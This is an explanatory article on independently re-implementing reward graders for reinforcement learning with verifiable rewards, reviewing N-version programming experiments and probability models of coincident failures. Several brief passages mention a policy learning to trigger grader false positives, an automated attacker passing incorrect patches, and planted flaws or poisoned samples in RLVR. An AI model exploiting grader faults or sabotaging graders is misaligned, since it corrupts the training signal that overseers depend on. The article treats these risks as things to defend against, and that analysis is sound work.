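# Independent re-implementation of reward graders and the lessons of N-version programming

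## Reward graders and the ways they go wrong

A reward grader is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Graders are used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which fine-tunes a pretrained model on rewards from automatic checks. The grader compares an answer with a known solution, or runs the code in the answer against tests. Much of the literature calls this program a "verifier" or "checker". Because the model is trained to earn more reward, a fault in the grader can show up in the model's behaviour. One proposed safeguard is to have several builders write the same grader separately, from the same specification, and compare the verdicts. Software engineers have called this technique N-version programming since the 1970s, and have disagreed about its value for nearly as long.

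### From verdict to training signal

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, trace the name RLVR to a post-training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One round of training goes roughly like this. The policy, which is the model in training, receives a question and writes a group of answers. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

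$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The formula depends only on the grader's rewards, not on whether an answer was actually right.

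A maths grader is a convenient example because its job sounds trivial. It extracts the final answer from the policy's text, often from a box that the prompt asked for, and normalises it by removing spaces, dollar signs and similar characters. Then it compares the result with the reference answer, perhaps character by character, then as a number within some tolerance, then with a symbolic algebra package. If the reference is "1/2" and the policy answers "0.5", the character comparison fails, but a later one should accept the answer.

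If the builder leaves out the later comparisons, the grader rejects "0.5" for "1/2". This is a false negative, meaning a correct answer gets no reward. If the builder instead sets the numeric tolerance at one percent, the grader accepts "0.501" for "1/2", which is a false positive. Code graders make the same kinds of errors. The usual example, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also uses, is a program that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit.

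Both errors distort training on the group of eight. If two answers are correct and the grader wrongly accepts a third, all three get +1.29, so training strengthens the wrong answer as much as the right ones, and strengthens the right ones less than it would have without the error. If the grader instead rejects one of the two correct answers, that answer gets −0.38 and becomes less likely. If only one of the eight is correct and the grader rejects it, every reward is 0, every $A_i$ is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the question. This last case should matter most on hard questions, where correct answers are rare.

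Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a grader's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. A false positive that the policy can learn to trigger is an exploitable error.

### How often graders are wrong

Rule-based maths graders err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular ones on answers from a strong open reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four datasets. For example, a grader may handle a change of units badly and reject "180 minutes" because the reference has "3 hours". The graders also missed more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, which is a problem when they are used to improve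 models. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four grader configurations without labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a provable false negative. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and two configurations of the same library, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of reference answers and rewrites. The spread between graders that supposedly do the same job is more useful than the percentages themselves. Real models do not produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so the percentages do not predict error rates in a training run.

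For code, the best evidence comes from two OpenAI audits of benchmarks used across the industry. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python repositories. A model is given the bug report and the repository, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden unit tests. Three experts had reviewed each task before it was included. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description did not specify.

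In one ordinary example of these faults, a task asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams from Python code. The hidden tests imported `get_annotation`, a helper function that the original human author had happened to create. The task description did not mention that name, so a working fix that named its functions differently crashed the tests on import.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a model kept failing them. It comes to 82 tasks, so at least about 16% of the full set is flawed, even if nothing is wrong with the other 362. The sample probably includes few tasks whose tests accept bad fixes, since a model would seldom fail those. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Rajan that fills part of this gap. In it, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

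OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a human making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), while a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's own estimate is about 30%, and it withdrew the recommendation. Here some of the faults did let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark.

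Training pipelines have defects similar to those in benchmarks. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents and lists the faults its developers found in their own rewards before they added defences. In 2.5% of cases the grader itself applied the reference patch, so the reward did not depend on what the agent had written.

### Four origins of a fault

Gupta and Joshi sort grader errors by where they enter: the reference answer, the extraction and configuration, the checking code, or the policy's access to the grader. For deciding whether to build a grader twice, a more useful question is how many of the builders would end up with the same fault. Sorted that way, errors have four origins.

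The simplest failure is an honest mistake in one version, meaning one of several programs that separate builders write from the same specification. One of Xin's four graders compares numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, this grader rejected all of them for references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. The other three graders rejected every off-by-one answer.

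Other faults are mistakes that many builders would make, such as thinking of an answer as "1/2" and forgetting that a model writing prose will end the sentence with a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop or line break after a correct answer, caused failures in all four of Xin's graders. One Math-Verify configuration rejected 50.0% of the rewrites in this category, the other 37.2%, and a string-based grader from the DeepSeek-Math project 4.4%. The fourth grader, the one with the loose tolerance, crashed on 694 of them, the same number that the string-based grader rejected. The matching count suggests that the same inputs caused both to fail, although it does not prove it. As far as one can tell, no builder copied the bug from another.

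Errors in the specification, the reference answer or a shared library can affect every version of a grader. If the answer key has "1/3" where the truth is "1/2", even a flawless grader rejects "0.5". Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that parsing the reference answer directly with the Math-Verify library can alter the mathematical expression, and that the reference had to be wrapped in a box first. Math-Verify's behaviour also changed between releases. Independently built graders that call the same parser get the same altered reference.

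Whether builders inherit an error depends on what they start from. In the `get_annotation` case, a builder given only the bug report would have no reason to test for that name, so the mismatch with the original tests would show immediately. A builder given the original test file as the specification would reproduce the fault.

The last origin is a flaw that one builder plants on purpose, which makes the program a poisoned grader. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports deliberate sabotage of this kind of training, though through poisoned training samples rather than the grader's code. A planted flaw resembles an honest mistake in that only one version has it, but a saboteur can make the flaw affect inputs that nobody is likely to test.

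### N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977 and 1978, adapting an idea from hardware. Engineers who need a reliable circuit install three copies and let the majority decide, which works because physical parts wear out at different times. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so Chen and Avizienis proposed having the program written several times instead. A specification first fixes the required functions, the data formats, the points at which results are compared and what happens when they differ. Separate groups then each write a version without talking to each other, preferably using different algorithms and programming languages. At run time, all the versions receive the same input, and a program called the comparator passes on the output that most of them agree on.

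The attraction is easy to calculate. Let each of three versions fail on a fraction $p$ of inputs. If the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on a fraction $p^2$, and the majority is wrong on

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

of inputs. With $p = 0.01$ that is about 0.0003, so three mediocre programs outperform any one of them by a factor of more than thirty. The step from $p$ to $p^2$ is the independence assumption, the claim that programs written separately also fail separately. Hardware engineers have physical reasons for a claim like that. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* starts from the observation that the same conclusion "is not immediate for software", where the failures come from mistakes in design. When two versions fail on the same input, the event is a coincident failure, and anything the versions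 share that brings it about, be it a library or a misconception, is a common cause. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, put the assumption to the test in 1986, and it did not hold.

For decades, cost limited N-version programming to safety-critical systems, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, links the recent renewed interest to language models, which have made an extra version cheap.

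Extra versions can serve two purposes, which discussions of the technique tend to conflate. One is masking, in which the versions run side by side in service and a vote hides the fault of whichever version is wrong. This takes at least three versions and a correct majority on each input. Masking is hard to achieve in grading. A program that computes a flight path can be wrong in many ways, so two faulty versions may well give different wrong numbers, which the comparator can detect. A grader only accepts or rejects, so two versions that are both wrong about an answer necessarily agree. If a panel of three includes both Math-Verify configurations, and both reject a correct answer because of a trailing full stop, the panel rejects the answer even if the third version accepts it.

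The other purpose is to expose faults. The versions grade a stock of answers, before training or alongside it, and a person looks into any disagreement. Two versions are enough, because they only have to differ somewhere in the stock and need not both be right on any particular input. A single disagreement over 10,001 can lead someone to the tolerance, and one repair then removes the fault for every large number. However, a disagreement does not show which version is at fault, and there may be more disagreements than anyone will read, as with the two configurations that differed on half their inputs. Agreement is even harder to interpret, since it may mean that both versions are right, that both have the same fault, or that the stock contained no input on which a fault would show.

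Exposing faults is the more promising use for a reward grader because it demands less, and a team can stop a grader and repair it, which it cannot do with an aircraft in flight. How useful a rebuild is then depends on which of the four sources of faults it exposes: slips, common mistakes, upstream errors or planted flaws.

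## What happened when separate teams wrote the same program

Until the mid-1980s, the assumption that separately written programs fail independently rested on argument rather than statistical evidence. Several research groups had written programs in multiple versions, but two of them treated an output as correct whenever their versions agreed, so they could not detect errors that the versions shared. Others did find shared errors, but their studies were not designed to support statistical conclusions. Engineers still used the technique in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish State Railways' signals around Gothenburg, each of which relied on two separately written programs. John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, then designed an experiment to test whether separately written versions fail together more often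 than chance predicts.

### The launch interceptor experiment

Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote the same program in Pascal. The program is a simple piece of an anti-missile system. It reads a long list of parameters and up to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes. It checks fifteen launch conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, combines the results by rules that are also part of the input, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. For each input, Knight and Leveson compared the final decision and all the intermediate results that the specification required, 241 yes-or-no results in total. They counted a version as failing if any of these was wrong or if it crashed.

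They were careful about what the versions would have in common. They rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that had surfaced when a group at the Research Triangle Institute used the same problem. They told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions only by email so that nobody would pick up a hint from a spoken reply. They also gave every student the same function for comparing real numbers to a limited precision, because harmless rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier study.

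The students spent an average of about 48 hours each on the program. They had fifteen worked examples for debugging, and the program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Each version got a different set of cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from every version and made the failures look more independent than they were. The test could still miss rare faults, since a program that fails on one input in a thousand passes 200 random cases with probability $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%.

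Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the versions on one million random inputs. Knight and Leveson estimated that this equaled about twenty years of service, assuming that the radar meets an unusual situation every ten minutes. A twenty-eighth version, called the "gold" program, supplied the correct answers. It came from the earlier study, where it had already run several million tests. A fault common to the gold program and all 27 versions would have gone unnoticed, but that would have made the versions look more independent than they were.

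Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 tests, just under 1%. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

### Failures in common

To find out how many tests should defeat two or more versions if failures are independent, write $p_i$ for the failure rate of version $i$, which is its number of failures divided by a million. The probability that none of the 27 versions fails on a given test is

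$$P_0 = \prod_{i=1}^{27} (1 - p_i)$$

and the probability that exactly one fails is

$$P_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{27} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}\, P_0$$

Each term of the sum takes $P_0$ and swaps the success of version $i$ for a failure. The remaining probability covers two or more failures:

$$P_{more} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

The versions had 18,962 failures in total. If they failed independently, their individual failure rates would give a probability of $P_0 = 0.981165$ that no version fails on a given test and $P_1 = 0.018708$ that exactly one does. That leaves $P_{more} = 0.000127$ for two or more, or about 127 of the million tests. In the experiment, two or more versions failed on 1,255 tests.

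| Versions failing on the same test | Tests expected under independence | Tests observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 126 | 551 |
| Exactly three | 0.45 | 343 |
| Four or more | 0.001 | 361 |

Pairs of versions failed together about four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The lower rows are more surprising. Under independence, it would take about a thousand experiments of this size to see one test that four versions all failed, but in this experiment eight versions failed on each of two tests.

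Knight and Leveson checked whether luck could explain the gap by treating the number of multiple failures, $K$, as a binomial variable and computing

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{more}}{\sqrt{nP_{more}(1 - P_{more})}}$$

with $K = 1{,}255$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The denominator is the standard deviation that the count would have under independence, about 11.3, so the observed count lies about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. They print $z = 100.51$, while their published failure counts give 100.2, a discrepancy too small to matter. Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

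Knight and Leveson's data are evidence against the idea that programmers made the same mistakes because they had the same teachers. All the common faults they found in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 tests that version 8, from Virginia, failed. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

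### Why the versions failed together

The 27 programs contained 45 faults. By Knight and Leveson's preliminary count, roughly half of these involved two or more programs. The faults confined to one program were mostly common mistakes. One student forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures. Another passed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, which made the program fail 1,297 of the million tests.

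The shared faults were subtler. The specification asks the program to compare angles, but four students compared their cosines. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in limited precision, because the cosine hardly changes near zero. An angle of 0.0005 radians differs from zero in the fourth decimal place, but its cosine, 0.999999875, differs from 1 only in the seventh. Those four programs therefore disagreed with the gold program in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one fail on the same test only eight times, so programmers can share a misconception without often failing together because of it.

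More than one student made another mistake in the part of the program that decides whether three points lie on a straight line. The program can check this using the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 degrees or 180 degrees, and it is 180 degrees when the chosen point lies between the other two. These students forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those tests.

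Knight and Leveson attribute the cosine error to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the missing case to a poor grasp of geometry. They blame neither on the specification. Like the forgotten full stop in a grader, both are mistakes that many builders would make even from a perfectly good specification.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that some students made equivalent logical errors, suggesting that parts of the problem were harder than others. It also describes a second mechanism, which is harder to guard against. Apparently different errors still produced correlated failures, because certain special inputs are difficult for several parts of the solution at once. A maths grader could easily have the same weakness. Suppose that one builder's parser mishandles negative exponents, while another builder's clean-up step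 deletes a hyphen that it treats as punctuation. These are different bugs, but both graders get $2^{-3}$ wrong. Brilliant and her colleagues also concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce such failures.

Failures can coincide for a third reason, which Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls error masking and traces to the logic of the task. It does not depend on what the programmers found hard. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake in one condition then reaches the output only when all the others are false, which happens on a fraction $q$ of inputs. If two versions get that condition wrong independently, on fractions $a$ and $b$ of inputs, their visible failure rates are $qa$ and $qb$, and they visibly fail together on a fraction $qab$. Independent failures would coincide on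 only $qa \times qb = q^2ab$, so the joint failures are $1/q$ times as frequent as independence would predict, even though the mistakes are unrelated.

Bishop points out that the launch interceptor specification is full of such OR logic. Each launch condition depends on many radar points, so a correct result for some can mask a wrong result for others. He estimates that masking could raise joint failures in this problem by one or two orders of magnitude, and says the problem may be "something of a worst case". This weakens the experiment as evidence about flight control, where most calculations are arithmetic, but not as evidence about reward graders, which can use the same OR logic. For example, a maths grader may accept an answer if any of its comparisons succeeds. If the character comparison settles 80% of the policy's answers, mistakes in the later comparisons can affect the verdict only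 on the remaining 20%, and two graders with unrelated mistakes there will fail together five times as often as independence predicts.

The faults also varied greatly in how easily a random test could hit them. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reports work with Paul Ammann that mapped the inputs on which particular faults struck, by varying two coordinates and holding the rest fixed. The failing inputs formed patches in which the program was always wrong. The researchers mapped one patch in steps of 0.2 but needed steps of one millionth for another. Random inputs will hit the first kind of patch fairly soon but almost never the second, no matter how many versions are compared.

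### The objections and the replies

The experiment made Knight and Leveson unpopular with proponents of N-version programming. The criticism came mostly from Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed the technique with Chen, and from his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. After nearly five years of criticism, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in turn in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The reply is partisan and impatient in tone, but it contains enough numbers for a reader to judge most of the points.

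Avizienis's main objection was that the experiment had not tested N-version programming. He saw the technique as a rigorous development process, with rules for isolating and coordinating the teams, and said Knight and Leveson had measured only their own "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition, which asks for versions written independently, and that their rules for communication between programmers matched those of his later work. They added that their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the earlier UCLA experiments, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

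All the experiments in the dispute used students, so the objection to student programmers also applies to the critics' work. Professionals might still make fewer mistakes in common. The only evidence on this is one case, in which a California participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a version whose failures correlated with those of a version by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

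Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that a life-critical project would need more, but they had used the tests only to make sure that the versions were fit to study, and stricter testing would have removed the faults they wanted to observe. Kelly went further, arguing that related faults appear in versions that have not been systematically tested. The evidence on this point favours Knight and Leveson. In a German study of reactor protection software, which Bishop reviews, 12 of 104 faults originated in the specification, but after acceptance testing the specification accounted for 10 of the 18 that remained. Testing had removed most of the individual slips but few of the faults that came from the shared specification. In the UCLA study that the critics cited most often, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance,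 including only one identical pair. Later testing found five more, again including one identical pair.

The critics also thought the program was too small to allow diversity. Its specification was six pages long and its shortest version 327 lines, compared with 64 pages and at least 1,250 lines at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs are small by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which makes versions more alike. Neither side could measure diversity, so the argument was never settled. The objection matters little for reward graders, because a typical grader is also a small program.

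Another dispute concerned what counts as a failure. Joseph argued that a voting system goes wrong only if the failing versions produce the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson answered that a system with no majority has also failed. The distinction doesn't matter for pass/fail graders, because any that are wrong about the same submission give the same verdict.

Knight and Leveson wrote that the independence assumption failed for this one program, that the result might or might not extend to others, and that a voting system may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Much of the quarrel was about conclusions they had not drawn, such as that N-version programming does not work. They did recommend deferring its use in crucial systems until more evidence was available. Aviation regulators accept no more than about one critical failure in a billion hours, and Knight and Leveson knew of no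 demonstration that the technique could meet that standard. A reward grader does not need to be nearly that reliable. They also asked for more experiments, and in 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus reused the same specification with language models as the programmers, as Shape of Code reports.

### The experiments at UCLA, NASA and Hong Kong

Knight and Leveson's reply also collected the results of comparable studies. For each study, their table gives the vote of three as an average over the groups of three versions for which the study reported a result.

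| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, UCLA | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| UCLA, six languages | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |

The launch interceptor row shows how much dependent failures reduce the benefit of voting. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a vote of three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of nearly 18 but left it almost 40 times as high as the theory predicts. That is a useful improvement, but it would not justify certifying an aircraft on the assumption that versions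 fail independently.

The early UCLA studies were too small to support firm conclusions. Chen started with 16 programs, kept four and added three that the experimenters wrote. In Kelly's study, programmers worked from specifications in three notations, one of them plain English, and a vote among three programs was barely better than a single program.

In the six-language study of 1987, six teams of two, on full-time research pay for twelve weeks, each wrote the same flight-control program in a different language. Testing and inspection found 93 faults, of which only two were common to two versions. Bishop traces both to procedural lapses, namely an illegible passage in the specification and a team's failure to act on a change to it. This is the best evidence for Avizienis's view that a disciplined process prevents shared faults. But the researchers counted faults and never tested how often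 the versions failed together, which is what matters for a vote. Across the experiments that Bishop reviews, the choice of language bore little relation to the number of common faults.

A later flight-control study by the University of Iowa and Rockwell used the same disciplined process with much heavier testing. After a first acceptance test, 7 of its 12 versions were free of known faults, and after a second test, 11 were. Bishop reports that, using the versions as they stood after the first test, a vote of three was on average about 13 times as reliable as a single version. Nobody varied the process and the testing separately, so we can't tell which of them produced the improvement.

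The NASA study is the closest thing to an independent repetition of the launch interceptor experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of a navigation program. The program estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. The versions went through 75 acceptance tests, 1,196 certification tests and then 920,746 simulated operational inputs. Seven of the twenty passed every operational test, but on some inputs as many as eight versions failed at once. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the NASA group, which included one of their critics, John Kelly, came to the same conclusion as they had.

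The NASA versions failed together for reasons similar to those in the launch interceptor programs. Bishop blames misunderstandings of the specification and of the problem itself. He also describes two dissimilar faults, in different versions, in the code that detects broken sensors. Both took effect when a sensor's status changed, so the versions failed in the same bursts. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which seems to describe the same programs at the earlier system-test stage, reports 61 distinct faults. Seven of these were similar across versions, some across as many as 14. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing, and specification ambiguities caused the two difficult ones.

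Published summaries disagree about how much voting reduced failures in the NASA study. Knight and Leveson's table implies a factor of 30. Bishop gives an average factor of 4, with wide variation: 60% to 80% of the possible groups of three masked every failure, while one group in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less. Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005) gives a factor of 80 to 330. That range seems to depend on a single-version failure rate of 0.069, but the paper also reports almost 100,000 failures across fourteen versions with 920,746 tests each, which is a rate below 0.01. Replacing 0.069 with Knight and Leveson's 0.006 lowers the range to about 7 to 29. The most defensible estimate is therefore a factor between 4 and 30.

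Cai and colleagues compared the NASA versions with a new set written for the same navigation problem. The new set came from a project that Lyu, Huang and colleagues had designed and described in *An Empirical Study on Testing and Fault Tolerance for Software Reliability Engineering*. For that project, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the program in C, seventeen years after the NASA teams had written theirs in Pascal. They worked from a specification that the earlier project had already corrected. All 34 versions passed about 1,200 acceptance tests. On 100,000 further random inputs, only four versions failed at all, and only 57 inputs made two versions fail at once. All 57 involved a failure of version 34, whose team had hard-coded intermediate results to suit the input of one test case.

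A vote of three improves reliability about 450 times in Cai and colleagues' experiment, less than the 900 to 20,000 times they report. Their range relies on an estimate that three versions are eleven times as reliable as two, which they get by dividing the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But each pair of versions belongs to 32 groups, and when both members of the pair fail, none of those groups has a correct majority. Counted this way, the average group of three fails on about 0.3 of the 100,000 inputs, against 139 for the average version. This is still the best result in the literature on human programmers, though much of it comes from 30 of the 34 versions having no failures left to mask.

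The two projects, seventeen years apart, had some faults in common. In both, some teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits (11 teams in the NASA project and 4 in Hong Kong). Shared faults were most common in the module that formats numbers for a display, even though it was the simplest part of the task and the specification described it clearly. Cai and colleagues suspect that the programmers paid it too little attention. The code in a reward grader that strips spaces and full stops is just as simple and as easy to neglect.

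### Voting compared with testing and code reading

The effort spent on an extra version could also be put to other uses. *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (Shimeall and Leveson, 1991) applied five techniques to separately written versions of one program, eight of them according to Knight and Leveson's reply. Two of the techniques were voting and run-time assertions, which are checks written into the code to stop the program when a value looks wrong. The other three are applied before anyone uses the program. They are testing; code reading, in which a person works out from uncommented code what it does; and static analysis, in which a tool looks for suspicious uses of data without running the program.

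Voting was a poor replacement for the other techniques. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis on the same comparison, concludes that a vote among untested programs may improve the results too little to justify its use where reliability matters. Most of the faults were caught by only one of the five techniques, so a team that replaces code review with a second version should expect to miss faults that a reviewer would have found, and vice versa. Knight and Leveson's reply adds that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They suggest that the people who write the tests overlook the same cases as the people who write the programs.

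These results concern voting, which discards much of the information in a disagreement. Back-to-back testing, which compares the versions to expose faults rather than mask them, has a better record. Bishop reviews a European project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program. When the researchers repeated the testing by comparing the three programs with one another, they found 31 of 33 distinct faults. Back-to-back testing found 18 of 27 faults in a study of the launch interceptor programs and 123 of 270 in a study of a different program. In both studies it did as well as any alternative method.

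Bishop thinks a difference in procedure partly explains the gap between 31 of 33 and the lower figures. In the European project, the researchers analyzed all three programs after any discrepancy. The other two studies counted a fault as detected only if the faulty program was outvoted, so they recorded a miss when two versions shared a mistake and the third was right. The European researchers also repaired each fault and reran the comparison, which uncovered faults that the earlier ones had hidden.

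Researchers on the European project called its three original programs "perfect" after the programs' initial testing. When they compared these programs with the ones from the repeated testing, they found that the originals shared a fault caused by an error in the acceptance test.

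## Estimating what another version is worth

In the experiments with human programmers, a vote of three versions was between 1.4 and about 450 times as reliable as a single version. A team considering a second grader cannot commission twenty-seven of them to measure how much reliability it would gain, so it needs a way to estimate the gain beforehand. Most of the literature uses a probability model for this that two NASA researchers published in 1985.

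### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat writing a program as a random draw. Of all the builders who might write the grader, let $\theta(x)$ be the share whose version would fail on input $x$. If half of their versions would fail on an input, for example, it has $\theta = 0.5$. Eckhardt and Lee call $\theta$ the intensity of coincident errors, but later authors call it the difficulty function. The calculation also depends on how often each input occurs in service, and $E$ below stands for an average over inputs weighted by those frequencies.

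Draw one version and one input at random, and the version fails with probability $E[\theta]$. Now fix the input and draw two versions. Neither builder influences the other, so both versions fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x) \times \theta(x)$. In service nobody knows which input comes next, so the last step is to average that square over all inputs:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

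The first term on the right is the product of the two single failure rates, which is how often both versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative. So two versions will, on average, fail together more often than that, unless every input that occurs in service is equally difficult.

The derivation does not involve a shared library, a leaked hint or a bad specification. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of these models, remark that supporters of N-version programming might regard such complete separation between builders as an unattainable ideal, yet the failures are still correlated. This is because an input that made one version fail is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

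Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. The effect is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. Program inputs vary much more in difficulty, since most cause no errors and a few cause errors in many versions.

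### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of the answers a maths grader sees are hard, perhaps because of unusual units or notation, and that one builder in ten gets the verdict on such an answer wrong. On the other 99%, one builder in ten thousand does. These numbers are invented, but they make the formula concrete:

$$E[\theta] = 0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011$$

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.01 \times 0.10^2 + 0.99 \times 0.0001^2 \approx 0.0001$$

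One version fails on about 11 answers in 10,000, and two fail together on about 1 in 10,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on a fraction of about $0.0011^2$, or 0.0000012, of answers. Joint failures are about 83 times as frequent as that, but still only one-eleventh as frequent as the failures of one version. Both ratios are correct, so someone could argue for or against a second grader by quoting only one of them.

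A majority vote of three versions does less well than the pair. On an input of difficulty $\theta$, it fails with probability $3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3$. Averaged over the inputs, this is about 0.00028, only 4 times better than one version. If the versions failed independently, the improvement would be about 300 times. The vote does worse than the pair because it contains three pairs of versions and fails if both versions in any of them fail. However, the pair's factor of 11 assumes that someone resolves every disagreement correctly, whereas the vote needs no one to resolve disagreements.

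As long as most failures come from the hard inputs, these factors depend on how many builders get those inputs wrong, and hardly on how rare the inputs are. If the easy inputs cause no failures, the gains are as follows.

| Share of builders who fail on a hard input | Gain from a second version, with disagreements resolved | Gain from a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | 34 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
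| 30% | 3.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | none |
| 70% | 1.4 times | worse than one version |

The table suggests that a buyer should try to find out how many builders would make the same mistake. A second version nearly always exposes a slip that one builder in a hundred makes, such as a mistyped variable, but a mistake that most builders make is nearly as likely to be in the second version as in the first. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example of such common mistakes, with five possible inputs and four possible programs, in which 60% and 70% of builders get the two most common difficult inputs wrong. One program fails with probability 0.0058 and two fail together with probability 0.0037, so the second version removes little more than a third of the failures.

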